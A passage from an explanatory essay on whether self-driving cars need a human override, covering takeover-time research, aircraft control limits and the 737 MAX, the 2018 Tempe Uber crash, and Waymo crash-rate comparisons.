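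Engineers call it mode confusion when a driver is wrong about which functions are on. Switching everything off when the driver first touches a control would be clearer, but it would be dangerous if the driver had braked with no hands on the wheel. United Nations rules for Level 2 cars therefore give an example of a safe strategy in which the car keeps steering until the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Under the Level 3 rules, the effect of braking also depends on whether the driver is holding the wheel. This is probably the best available compromise, but few drivers will know that the same press of the brake can have different effects.

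*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examined how people take over from driver assistance on ordinary roads. Braking came as a short pulse that peaked just after the system disengaged, but steering activity stayed high for several seconds. A car that treated the release of the brake as the end of the override could resume assistance while the driver was still correcting the steering.

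Drivers need to be able to tell at a glance what the car is controlling and what they must do themselves. In a Level 3 car, the United Nations rules require a symbol with "A" or "AUTO" while the system is active, and a second signal that the driver can notice without looking directly at it. When the system switches off, these signals disappear and the car makes a sound. The sound is not required if the driver was responding to a transition demand that was already audible. In that case, the only confirmation that the driver is now in control may be that the warnings stop. For Level 2 cars, the rules require only that the controls and displays "be designed not to cause mode confusion".

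### When no shaft connects the wheel to the road

In most cars, a steel shaft still joins the steering wheel to the front wheels, and the self-driving system steers with a motor that acts on the same mechanism. If the driver applies more force than the motor, she can turn the wheels even if the software doesn't respond to her input. A cap on the motor's torque, like the 5 N·m limit in the 2022 simulation, should let the driver overpower the motor.

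Depending on its strength and software, the motor can also overpower the driver instead of just guiding the driver's hands. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a system that teaches race driving through the steering wheel. The sum of the learner's torque and the system's determines where the car goes. To give the system full authority, the software generates a torque that ideally cancels out the learner's. As the learner improves, the system withdraws until the learner does all of the steering.

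Steer-by-wire removes the shaft that connects the steering wheel to the front wheels. A sensor reads the angle of the steering wheel, a computer determines the response, and a motor turns the front wheels. A second motor imitates the feel of the road. Brake-by-wire turns a press of the pedal into an electrical signal, although some designs keep a hydraulic backup.

Steer-by-wire has advantages for an override. The steering wheel can stay still while the system drives, so a knee resting against it does no harm. Engineers can also choose how hard the wheel resists, so a regulator could require the same resistance in every car. But in a car without a mechanical backup, the driver can't physically overpower the system. Her command is a number in a computer, and the software can reduce, delay or discard it.

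An override that has to work after a computer failure therefore needs its own sensor, wiring and power supply, connected to brakes or steering that still work. If the computer that drives the car also reads the brake pedal, pressing the pedal does nothing when that computer freezes. A separate pedal sensor doesn't help if its signal passes through the frozen computer, and sending the signal to a second computer doesn't help if both computers have lost the same power supply.

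Sharing even one part between two routes can make total failure much more likely. Suppose each route fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. If the routes share a power connector that fails once in 10 million hours, total failure becomes about 1,000 times more likely.

A separate computer can also monitor the ADS and disengage it. *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a monitor that disengaged the ADS and warned a safety driver when the car broke preset limits. These included a speed limit of 40 km/h and, above 25.2 km/h, a maximum steering wheel angle of 175 degrees. The tests took place in a restricted area without traffic, with a trained person ready to take over. In a car with an inattentive user, the monitor would have to hand control to a backup that could stop the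 car, because disengaging the ADS would otherwise leave the car without a driver.

### A driver who steers into danger

The choice is hardest when nothing has malfunctioned. Suppose a driver on a motorway steers left to change lanes, and the automated driving system has detected a motorcycle beside the car that she hasn't noticed. If the car follows her steering, it will hit the motorcyclist. Existing approval rules for Level 3 cars allow the system to suppress her input here, and in this example it should.

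But the computer cannot distinguish this case from ones that call for the opposite response. The motorcycle may be a false detection, or the driver may be avoiding something the system has missed, like the row of cones in the earlier example.

Whether the car should follow the driver's command or its own depends on how often the system is right when the two disagree and how much harm each mistake would do. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the system should block the driver's command whenever the system is more likely than not to be right. If wrongly blocking a swerve would do four times as much harm as wrongly allowing one, it should block the swerve only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. A good record on ordinary trips doesn't show that the system is this reliable when it disagrees with the driver, since sudden swerves are rare and may happen because the system has missed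 something.

The United Nations rules require a Level 3 car to record each time it reduces or suppresses a driver's input. The times need only be accurate to within a second, but the record must show the order of events that share a timestamp. Regulators could collect better evidence of how often the car is right by having investigators match these records with camera footage.

### What aircraft limits suggest

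Aircraft makers have disagreed about the same choice for decades. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners have hard limits. In normal operation, the computers do not let the pilot stall the aircraft, bank it too steeply or overload its structure, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing uses soft limits on the 777 and 787, so the controls become harder to move and warnings sound, but the pilot can still exceed the limits, according to Airways.

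Airbus (2023) credits the latest generations of airliners that have such protections with an 89% reduction in accidents caused by loss of control in flight. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the protections, because newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways. It is also not evidence that hard limits work better than soft ones, because Airbus includes the 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the aircraft with protections.

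*Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a report for a pilots' union, compares the two kinds of limit directly. Test pilots flew an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777 through the manoeuvre crews use to avoid hitting a mountain. Neither kind of limit had a distinct advantage in the aircraft's raw performance, but pilots reached the target climb sooner and more consistently in the Airbus because they could pull the stick all the way back.

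The team still preferred soft limits, but admitted that this was a subjective judgement. They worried about situations the designers had not foreseen. Aviation Today (1999) quotes Rogers as saying that a violent pull-up may damage an aircraft's structure, but that the structure "is more severely compromised by terrain impact".

Rogers gave a real example of an unforeseen situation. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw and skidded on the water. Its wheels carried too little weight for the computers to detect the landing, so the computers blocked reverse thrust and the other means of slowing down. By the time these became available, the remaining runway was too short to stop on. The crew knew the aircraft was on the ground but could not override the computers.

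For cars, this evidence supports a soft limit on steering, with a wheel that stiffens when the system detects a danger but still turns if the driver pushes hard enough. Rogers also suggested hard limits with an "instinctive cut-out" switch, but a driver would have little time to find one. According to the same report, unpublished research suggested that rising resistance works poorly on small controls, so Airbus may have had no choice but to use hard limits with its sidestick. A car with a small joystick could have the same problem.

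The analogy is limited because pilots train for these manoeuvres, and the most advanced terrain warning of the time gave them up to a minute to respond. A driver who has not seen a motorcycle alongside has perhaps a second, and may push through the resistance before understanding the reason for it. This is an argument for letting the car suppress the driver's command when a collision is imminent and the system's evidence is very strong.

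### The 737 MAX had an override

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to Flying. In both, a faulty sensor activated a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. The pilots had a badly designed override, though people often cite the crashes as proof that humans need one.

On every earlier Boeing airliner, a pilot could stop a runaway stabiliser by pulling back on the control column, according to an official review quoted by Satcom Guru (2019), an aviation blog. MCAS bypassed that protection, so the pilot's most natural reaction no longer worked. Pilots could still counter MCAS with switches on the column, but FAA (2020), a review by the US aviation regulator, explains that releasing those switches reset the system, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each correction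 stopped MCAS only briefly, and its repeated commands eventually moved the stabiliser too far for the column to overcome.

Two other switches cut off the stabiliser's motor altogether. On the first aircraft's previous flight, the captain used them to switch the motor off, restored it, saw the problem return and switched it off again, according to the US accident investigators at the NTSB. The next crew did not know this. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that Indonesian investigators counted the poor documentation of the earlier flight among nine contributing factors.

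Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise a fault within one second and react within another three, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by several countries' regulators. In those four seconds, MCAS would move the stabiliser by only about one degree, which seemed manageable. The reviewers found no studies that supported these response times. Research with airline pilots had found much slower responses, even to events the pilots expected.

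The redesigned system compares two sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more for a set time. Aviation Today (2020) reported that it acts only once each time the sensors indicate that the nose is too high, and weakly enough that the pilot can still control the nose with the column alone. Comparing sensors does not catch every fault. Rogers had warned two decades earlier that lightning could weld both sensors in place, making both wrong at once. The limit on the system's strength would still help in that case.

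A car could follow the same principles. The steering wheel and brake should override the system without a special switch, and the system should not repeat a manoeuvre a few seconds after the driver has corrected it. The FAA also required that safety after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. This matters even more on a road, because a car that a faulty system accelerates sideways at 3 metres per second squared would be a metre off its path after 0.8 seconds and 24 metres off after the four seconds that Boeing allowed its pilots.

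## How quickly and how well do people take over?

In experiments, drivers take over from an automated car in less than three seconds on average, which is quicker than the four seconds Boeing allowed its pilots. But this time is measured only until they first brake or steer, and they may need much longer to understand the traffic and drive normally again.

### When a takeover is complete

After a transition demand, a person who is watching a film has to look up, put down whatever they are holding, find the wheel and pedals, work out what is happening and decide how to respond. Then they steer or brake, and finally they steady the car.

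Researchers measure takeover time to different points in this sequence. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, distinguishes the first touch of the controls from the first conscious input. Experimenters usually count an input as conscious once the wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%. The time to the first touch changes little between traffic situations, perhaps because grabbing the wheel is partly a reflex. The time to the first conscious input varies more because it includes the time drivers spend thinking.

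In some experiments, even a button press counts as a takeover, though someone can press a button without knowing whether there is a car in the next lane. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, people watched videos or sent messages during automated driving, and their reaction time was measured up to when they pressed a "takeover" button. In *Highly automated driving*, a simulator experiment, drivers had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button.

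Even after a conscious input, drivers may keep correcting the steering for several seconds before they drive normally again. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) therefore measured reaction time separately from the quality of the takeover, which it assessed both objectively and by asking the drivers.

A fast takeover can also be a poor one. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers with little time respond sooner but drive worse, and may overreact. A very short takeover time can therefore be a sign of danger.

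### Where the 2.7-second average comes from

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so some individual drivers were slower still. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

People take over more slowly when they have more time. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Drivers with time to spare may sensibly check the mirrors or adjust their seat first, so a slow response in a calm situation is weak evidence that the driver could not have responded faster.

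*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied unhurried takeovers. Twenty-six drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it prompted them to take over. The readers took longer, and their times varied more. Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* gives the range of takeover times as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, at a simulated 70 mph (113 km/h). A car at that speed travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

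The 2.72-second average probably understates how long people would take to respond in an emergency on the road. The averages exclude anyone who did not respond at all, and they hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues caution against using their results to decide how much warning is safe.

Simulator participants can also get more practice at taking over than ordinary drivers do. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant took over nine times in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Each takeover request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, while the participant was doing a memory task. The car was travelling at 100 km/h, seven seconds from a collision ahead. A commuter who has been reading for an hour, and whose last takeover was a month ago, has had much less recent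 practice and has been away from driving for much longer.

Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Liang and colleagues cite separate data on 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, where the averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds. But these were test cars, and test drivers, whose job is to watch for failures, probably react faster than owners who are reading.

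### With a warning and without one

After issuing a transition demand, a Level 3 car normally allows the driver ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself. At 120 km/h, it travels 333 metres in that time. A driver who takes over after 2.72 seconds, or 91 metres, has more than seven seconds left, which Liang and colleagues call the "takeover buffer". A driver who needs 25 seconds has no buffer, but the car should already be stopping by then.

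More warning is not always better. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it. To give more warning, the car must also detect the problem early enough or cope with it while the driver gets ready.

None of this helps if the system fails without warning. Suppose the same car does not detect a stationary lorry that comes into view 150 metres ahead. The driver has to notice the lorry, realise that the car is not slowing down and then brake. The table assumes hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, which stops the car in about 69 metres.

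| Time until the driver brakes | Where the figure comes from | Distance covered before braking | Speed on reaching the lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s | Average in manufacturers' test cars | 38 m | Stops in time |
| 2.54 s | Average without a handheld device | 85 m | 29 km/h |
| 2.72 s | Average of all the groups | 91 m | 46 km/h |
| 3.61 s | Average with a handheld device | 120 m | 91 km/h |
| 10 s | Usual minimum after a Level 3 transition demand | 333 m | 120 km/h |

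An extra delay of 0.18 seconds, from 2.54 to 2.72 seconds, raises the impact speed by 17 km/h. The table shows a favourable case, in which the driver starts to react as soon as the lorry is visible and brakes fully at once. Someone looking at a screen may not react until it is too late.

In experiments that directly compared takeovers with and without a request, the request shortened the average response time by only 0.58 seconds. This does not show that silent failures are almost as easy to handle, because the drivers were responding to a staged critical event and the averages exclude anyone who missed it.

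Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, describe a silent failure on an evening in October 2022. A car with Level 2 driver assistance moved onto a curved exit ramp by itself but did not slow down. The assistance then switched off without warning. The driver swerved only just before the car hit the guardrail.

The researchers recreated such situations on a test track with two Level 2 cars. Neither car asked the driver to take over, although the cars gave other warnings in some tests. They concluded that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to take over braking and 1.87 seconds to take over steering. These numbers deserve little weight as limits for the public, because the two drivers were young, experienced and fully briefed, and they followed rules about when to intervene. For example, if the car did nothing, they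 waited until it was two seconds from a collision.

### Phones, sleep and boredom

Holding a phone or tablet slows people down more than looking at a screen does. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined, a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover, compared with 0.29 seconds for a visual task that left the hands free. Much of the delay may come from moving the arms back to the controls, so watching a film on the dashboard is probably safer than watching it on a phone. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

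Sleep affects the speed and the quality of a takeover differently. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, asked 24 people to sleep for no more than four hours the night before coming to a driving simulator. On three evenings, the participants could nap for 20, 40 or 60 minutes while the car drove. The seat then returned upright, an alarm sounded and they had 30 seconds to take over.

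The participants took over more slowly after the lightest stage of sleep than when they had been awake. After deeper sleep the delay was not statistically clear, but they made more driving errors, a more serious problem that takeover times alone would not have shown.

After deeper sleep, participants' hearts beat faster, but their brain activity still resembled sleep. The researchers suggest that the stress of taking over raised their heart rate. They recommend against waking people from deeper sleep to drive. If there is no alternative, they recommend giving people time to recover. A 30-second warning was enough for people to press a button on a straight, empty road, but that result would be a poor basis for letting fallback users sleep.

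Long, uneventful trips are harder to study, because an experiment with a takeover every minute or two does not reproduce them. *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (Mütze, 2024), a briefing for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), cites two studies of driver assistance. In one, drivers who had used it before were almost twice as likely to be distracted while using it as when driving manually. In the other, the longer drivers had used the system, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel.

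Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even though several studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by driving more cautiously.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make the human part of a job harder. She was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can, but leave the operator with the tasks they do not know how to automate. In a self-driving car, those would be the situations the automated driving system (ADS) cannot handle.

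She argues that manual skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner. She adds that operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. A beginner tends to overcorrect, and may then be unable to tell whether the machine is malfunctioning or their own last action was a mistake.

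Operators also need to know what has just been happening. According to Bainbridge, people who controlled plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who looks up from a film has a few seconds to do the same. He may see the car in front but not know that a motorcycle has been in his blind spot for the last kilometre.

Constant monitoring does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cited earlier research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people rarely have to intervene.

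The experiments support part of this. Drivers responded about one second faster on their second takeover, so recent practice seems to matter. But an experiment that lasts a few hours can't show how much skill drivers lose over years of automated commuting. Cars also differ from the plants Bainbridge described, because someone who uses a Level 3 system only on the motorway still drives manually in town and keeps some of their skill.

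Stopping is usually easier for a car, too. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. She saw the main difficulty in machines that cannot simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight. Her argument is therefore a much stronger objection to relying on a full takeover than to a command to stop.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system had been driving for about 19 minutes. The trained operator in the driver's seat had a television show streaming on her phone, although Uber's rules required her to watch the road and keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake.

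*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, gives a detailed timeline. The speeds below are converted from miles per hour.

| Time before impact | Speed | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | 71 km/h | Has not detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
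| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Reclassifies her as an unknown object and expects her to stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | Alternates between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
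| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Can no longer steer around her; suppresses braking for one second without an alert | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | Disengages | Takes control of the wheel |
| 0.7 s after | 60 km/h | Off | Brakes |

The ADS tracked the woman for more than five seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, which would have helped it predict her path.

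The override worked. The operator could disengage the ADS at once by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. She took the wheel about a second after she looked up, much faster than the 2.72-second average, but she had looked up too late.

An attentive operator could probably have stopped in time. The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, so it needed about 22 metres to stop. That left the operator 52 metres, or 2.6 seconds, to start braking. The investigators also concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

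Investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but Uber had made distraction more likely and more dangerous. It had cut the crew from two operators to one. A camera filmed the operator, but Uber rarely reviewed how operators behaved. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its own automated driving system was in use, without fully replacing them.

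Uber suppressed emergency braking for one second because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. Uber thus used the human override as a reason to leave out an automatic safeguard, but it did not alert the operator when that safeguard was missing.

The same thing has happened to ordinary motorists, not just to a professional test operator. In 2019, a lorry driver in Delray Beach, Florida, failed to give way to a Tesla. According to the NTSB finding that Mütze quotes, the Tesla's driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation, and he did not react to the lorry. He was using driver assistance, so he could have braked at any time, but an override could have helped only if he had noticed the danger created by the lorry driver's mistake.

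### Can alerts, training and monitoring close the gap?

Supporters of driver assistance reply that engineers can correct for these weaknesses. The evidence is best for alerts. In the few studies that compared them, drivers responded about 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual request. At 120 km/h, a car travels 47 metres in that time. The rest of the alert's design seems to matter less. Alerts that also indicated where the danger was did not make people respond faster, although they may have helped them respond better.

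The one-second improvement at a second takeover, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 33 metres, suggests that training could help too. However, many of those drivers were repeating a similar event on the same day, so some of the gain may come from expecting it. It is unclear how long the benefit lasts. Bainbridge also pointed out that no simulator can train people for faults nobody has foreseen. She thought training should teach general strategies instead.

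These savings come from different experiments and must overlap, so they should not be added together. The total for a better alert, a practised driver and no phone in the hand would be 1.41 + 1.00 + 1.33 = 3.74 seconds, which is more than the average takeover takes.

Driver monitoring is meant to keep people attentive before anything goes wrong. VDA's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), a study commissioned by the German carmakers' association, compared Level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel but monitored their gaze with systems that required hands on the wheel. The researchers ran a road trial around Munich, four simulator experiments and a survey. They found that hands-off drivers looked at the road at least as much as hands-on drivers and did not take longer to intervene.

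This is useful evidence that cameras can make up for drivers taking their hands off the wheel. But it compares one kind of assistance with another, so it doesn't show that monitored drivers are as attentive as people driving manually. The carmakers also had an interest in the result because they wanted to sell hands-off systems in Europe.

In *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, a review for the UK's Department for Transport, Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023) were less favourable. They found that drivers are less attentive with hands-on assistance than without it, and less attentive still with hands-off assistance. They also doubted that current monitoring systems detect inattention reliably. But the hands-off evidence came from North America, and British drivers may behave differently because they are generally less likely to do other things at the wheel.

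ETSC's simplest objection to monitoring is that the time limits are too generous. In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2024), Mütze criticised UN rules for Level 2 cars that let drivers look away for five seconds before a first warning. A car at 120 km/h covers 167 metres in that time. Mütze wanted a limit of two seconds, or 67 metres, because a 2006 study of everyday driving found that longer glances at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The EU's general rules for distraction warnings set the limit at 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h.

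Drivers can also trick the monitoring. In some cars, a weight hung on the steering wheel registers as hands. Cameras make this harder but not impossible.

ETSC's main objection is that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, and a shorter time limit would not address this. ETSC argued in January 2026 that eye tracking cannot detect this kind of distraction. Drivers who are paying attention may also fail to override the car. Mütze cites research in which drivers saw a hazard developing but did nothing because they wrongly believed that the car would deal with it.

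This leads to what ETSC calls the "automation paradox", in which people supervise a system less well as it improves. Mütze mentions a study that found no dangerous overreliance among users of Tesla's Autopilot. The study's explanation was that the system made enough mistakes to keep them alert. If so, drivers would become less attentive as mistakes became rarer, and regulators could not require cars to make mistakes regularly to prevent this. But the explanation is only a hypothesis, and the study has apparently disappeared from official channels.

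Mütze proposed prohibiting hands-off driving and unprompted lane changes at Level 2 until scientists agree they are safe, and developing Level 3 systems instead. That would be fairer to drivers, who would no longer be responsible for a car that does almost all the driving. But it would not make them better at noticing a failure that triggers no warning, because a Level 3 user is legally allowed to look away.

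Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and began monitoring operators' attentiveness in real time. It also made Volvo's automatic emergency braking available while the automated driving system was driving, so avoiding a collision no longer depended entirely on an operator looking up in time.

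## Would a mandatory override prevent more crashes than it causes?

An override prevents a crash when a person corrects the automated driving system's mistake, and it can cause one when a person interrupts a car that was driving safely. In a car that needs supervision, overrides almost certainly prevent more crashes than they cause. In a robotaxi with a good safety record, letting passengers take over would probably do more harm than good, but nobody has measured this directly.

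### The break-even calculation

The comparison depends on four numbers:

- E is how many crashes the car would have per million miles if nobody could override it.
- h is the share of those crashes that a person would avert.
- F is how many times per million miles someone overrides a car that was not going to crash.
- c is the chance that one of these needless overrides causes a crash.

An override reduces the number of crashes if

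E × h > F × c.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose E is 0.5 and h is 0.3. People then avert 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 crashes per million miles. If F is 100 and c is 0.002, needless overrides cause 100 × 0.002 = 0.2 crashes over the same distance. The override therefore adds a net 0.05 crashes per million miles, or one every 20 million miles.

If the average trip is five miles long, a million miles is 200,000 trips, so a hundred needless overrides per million miles would affect only one trip in 2,000.

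| Change to the illustration | Crashes averted | Crashes caused | Net effect per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 more |
| The person averts twice as many crashes (h = 0.6) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 fewer |
| The ADS would crash four times as often (E = 2) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 fewer |
| The ADS would crash a fifth as often (E = 0.1) | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.17 more |
| People override needlessly a fifth as often (F = 20) | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.11 fewer |
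| A needless override is a quarter as dangerous (c = 0.0005) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 fewer |

A fairly small change in any one of these numbers reverses the answer. With the others held constant, the override prevents more crashes than it causes once h exceeds 0.4, E exceeds 0.67, F drops below 75 or c drops below 0.0015.

As an ADS improves, E falls and an override has fewer crashes to prevent. People may also override less often as they come to trust the car, but they will probably also watch the road less, which lowers h. An override that was worth having in an early model could therefore do net harm in a later one.

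The formula counts all crashes equally, but an override that prevented one death would be worth having even if it caused several scraped bumpers. It also treats E as fixed, although a mandatory override could make some cars worse at driving themselves. Uber, for example, left out an automatic safeguard before the Tempe crash because it relied on its operator.

### How often driverless cars crash

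The best evidence on E comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and it compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Anyone reports an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
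| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo has a stake in these results. Outsiders can check its crash counts, which come from reports it must file with the US regulator, but Waymo supplies the mileage itself. It also had to estimate how many injury crashes human drivers never report to the police.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, independently compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. They read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The gap ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but the sample was small.

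These judgements were subjective, and the researchers still relied on Waymo's mileage. Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars. The differences were almost as large compared with the newest human-driven cars. Waymo took part in that research too.

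The results are all in the same direction, so Waymo's cars probably crash much less often than the average human driver. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a car "safe".

The other robotaxi companies don't publish their driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so nobody can calculate E for them. A universal override rule would apply to them too, and an override might be worth having in a less safe car.

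### Which crashes a passenger could prevent

A person inside could not have prevented many of the crashes that Waymo's cars still have. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes serious enough to report. The car was empty in 31 of them and standing still in 28. The researchers considered Waymo the main contributor, or possibly the main contributor, in only 10. In rear-end crashes between a Waymo and one other vehicle, the other vehicle hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit the other vehicle twice.

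These counts allow a rough estimate of how many crashes a passenger override could prevent. The 33 crashes with people aboard amount to 0.66 per million miles. If the car was moving in the same proportion of these as in all 64, about 0.37 per million miles happened while it was moving. If passengers averted one in ten of those, they would prevent about 0.04 crashes per million miles. At 100 needless overrides per million miles, the override would cause more crashes than it prevented if more than about one in 2,700 of them led to a crash.

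The one-in-ten figure is a guess. A watchful passenger might do better, for example by braking when another driver is about to run a red light, but most passengers have no reason to watch the road.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied driverless crashes from all US operators that report to the federal regulator. He had no mileage data, so he could compare the mix of crash types with that of human drivers, but not crash rates. He used a language model to classify the crashes from the companies' descriptions. Single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, between a fifth and just over half as large. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead.

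An attentive person can often steer or brake to keep a car from leaving the road or hitting the vehicle ahead. Crashes of these kinds seem to make up a relatively small share of driverless cars' crashes, so an override has less scope to help. But a company's cars could have this mix of crashes and still crash often.

Even when a self-driving car hits someone, an override might not have helped. In Santa Monica, a Waymo travelling at 27 km/h braked but still hit a child, who had minor injuries, according to the NTSB. To prevent the crash, a passenger would have had to anticipate the danger before the car responded to it, because braking at the same moment as the car would have added little.

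### What trained drivers prevented

To estimate h, researchers need to know what would have happened if a person had not intervened. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Waymo researchers Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) used simulation to find out. They studied 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix in 2019, all with a trained operator behind the wheel.

Whenever the operator had switched off the ADS, the researchers gave the software the same sensor data and let it continue driving in a simulation. If the simulated car's path crossed that of another road user, they also simulated that person's reaction, because the real person had been responding to the operator's driving. For example, if the ADS would have slowed for a pedestrian but the operator kept going, the driver behind did not need to brake in real life but probably would have braked in the simulated case.

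The simulations predicted contact with another road user after 27 disengagements. In four of these cases, another car tried to pass on the right as a Waymo slowed to turn right. The operator intervened each time, but in the simulations the ADS turned into the other car.

Operators therefore prevented about 4.4 contacts per million miles. Another 19 contacts actually happened with an operator in the car, so the operators averted 27 of 46 contacts, which gives an h of 0.59. They also made two of the remaining contacts less severe. This is good evidence that trained people who are watching the road can improve on an imperfect ADS.

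The study doesn't show that passengers could do the same, because the operators' only job was to supervise the car. The software also dates from 2019. Many of the contacts were minor, such as when a pedestrian or cyclist bumped into a stationary car, and none would have been likely to cause severe injuries. The researchers used a single predicted reaction for each road user, although real people's reactions vary.

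More than 99.9% of disengagements would not have ended in contact. Since 27 would have, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or about 4,400 per million miles. If more than one in a thousand had caused a contact, the operators would have caused more contacts than they prevented. The researchers counted every occasion on which the ADS was switched off, so many disengagements were probably routine, and 4,400 is far too high an estimate of F for emergency overrides.

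The simulations also weaken an older argument for compulsory controls. In 2016 John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, an American advocacy group, argued that Google's test results showed the need for a driver who could take control. Collision Repair's *New regulations say driverless cars need a driver capable of taking control* (2016) reported that people had taken over from Google's cars 341 times in 424,331 miles. Those takeovers were a sensible reason to keep test drivers in the cars. But a takeover doesn't always prevent a crash, and Simpson's figures didn't show how many of the 341 were necessary.

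### When an intervention makes things worse

In October 2018 a Waymo test car was driving itself at about 34 km/h in Mountain View, California, when a car on its left began to move into its lane. According to the crash report Waymo (2018) filed, the test driver took over and steered right, into the path of an overtaking motorcyclist. The collision injured the motorcyclist.

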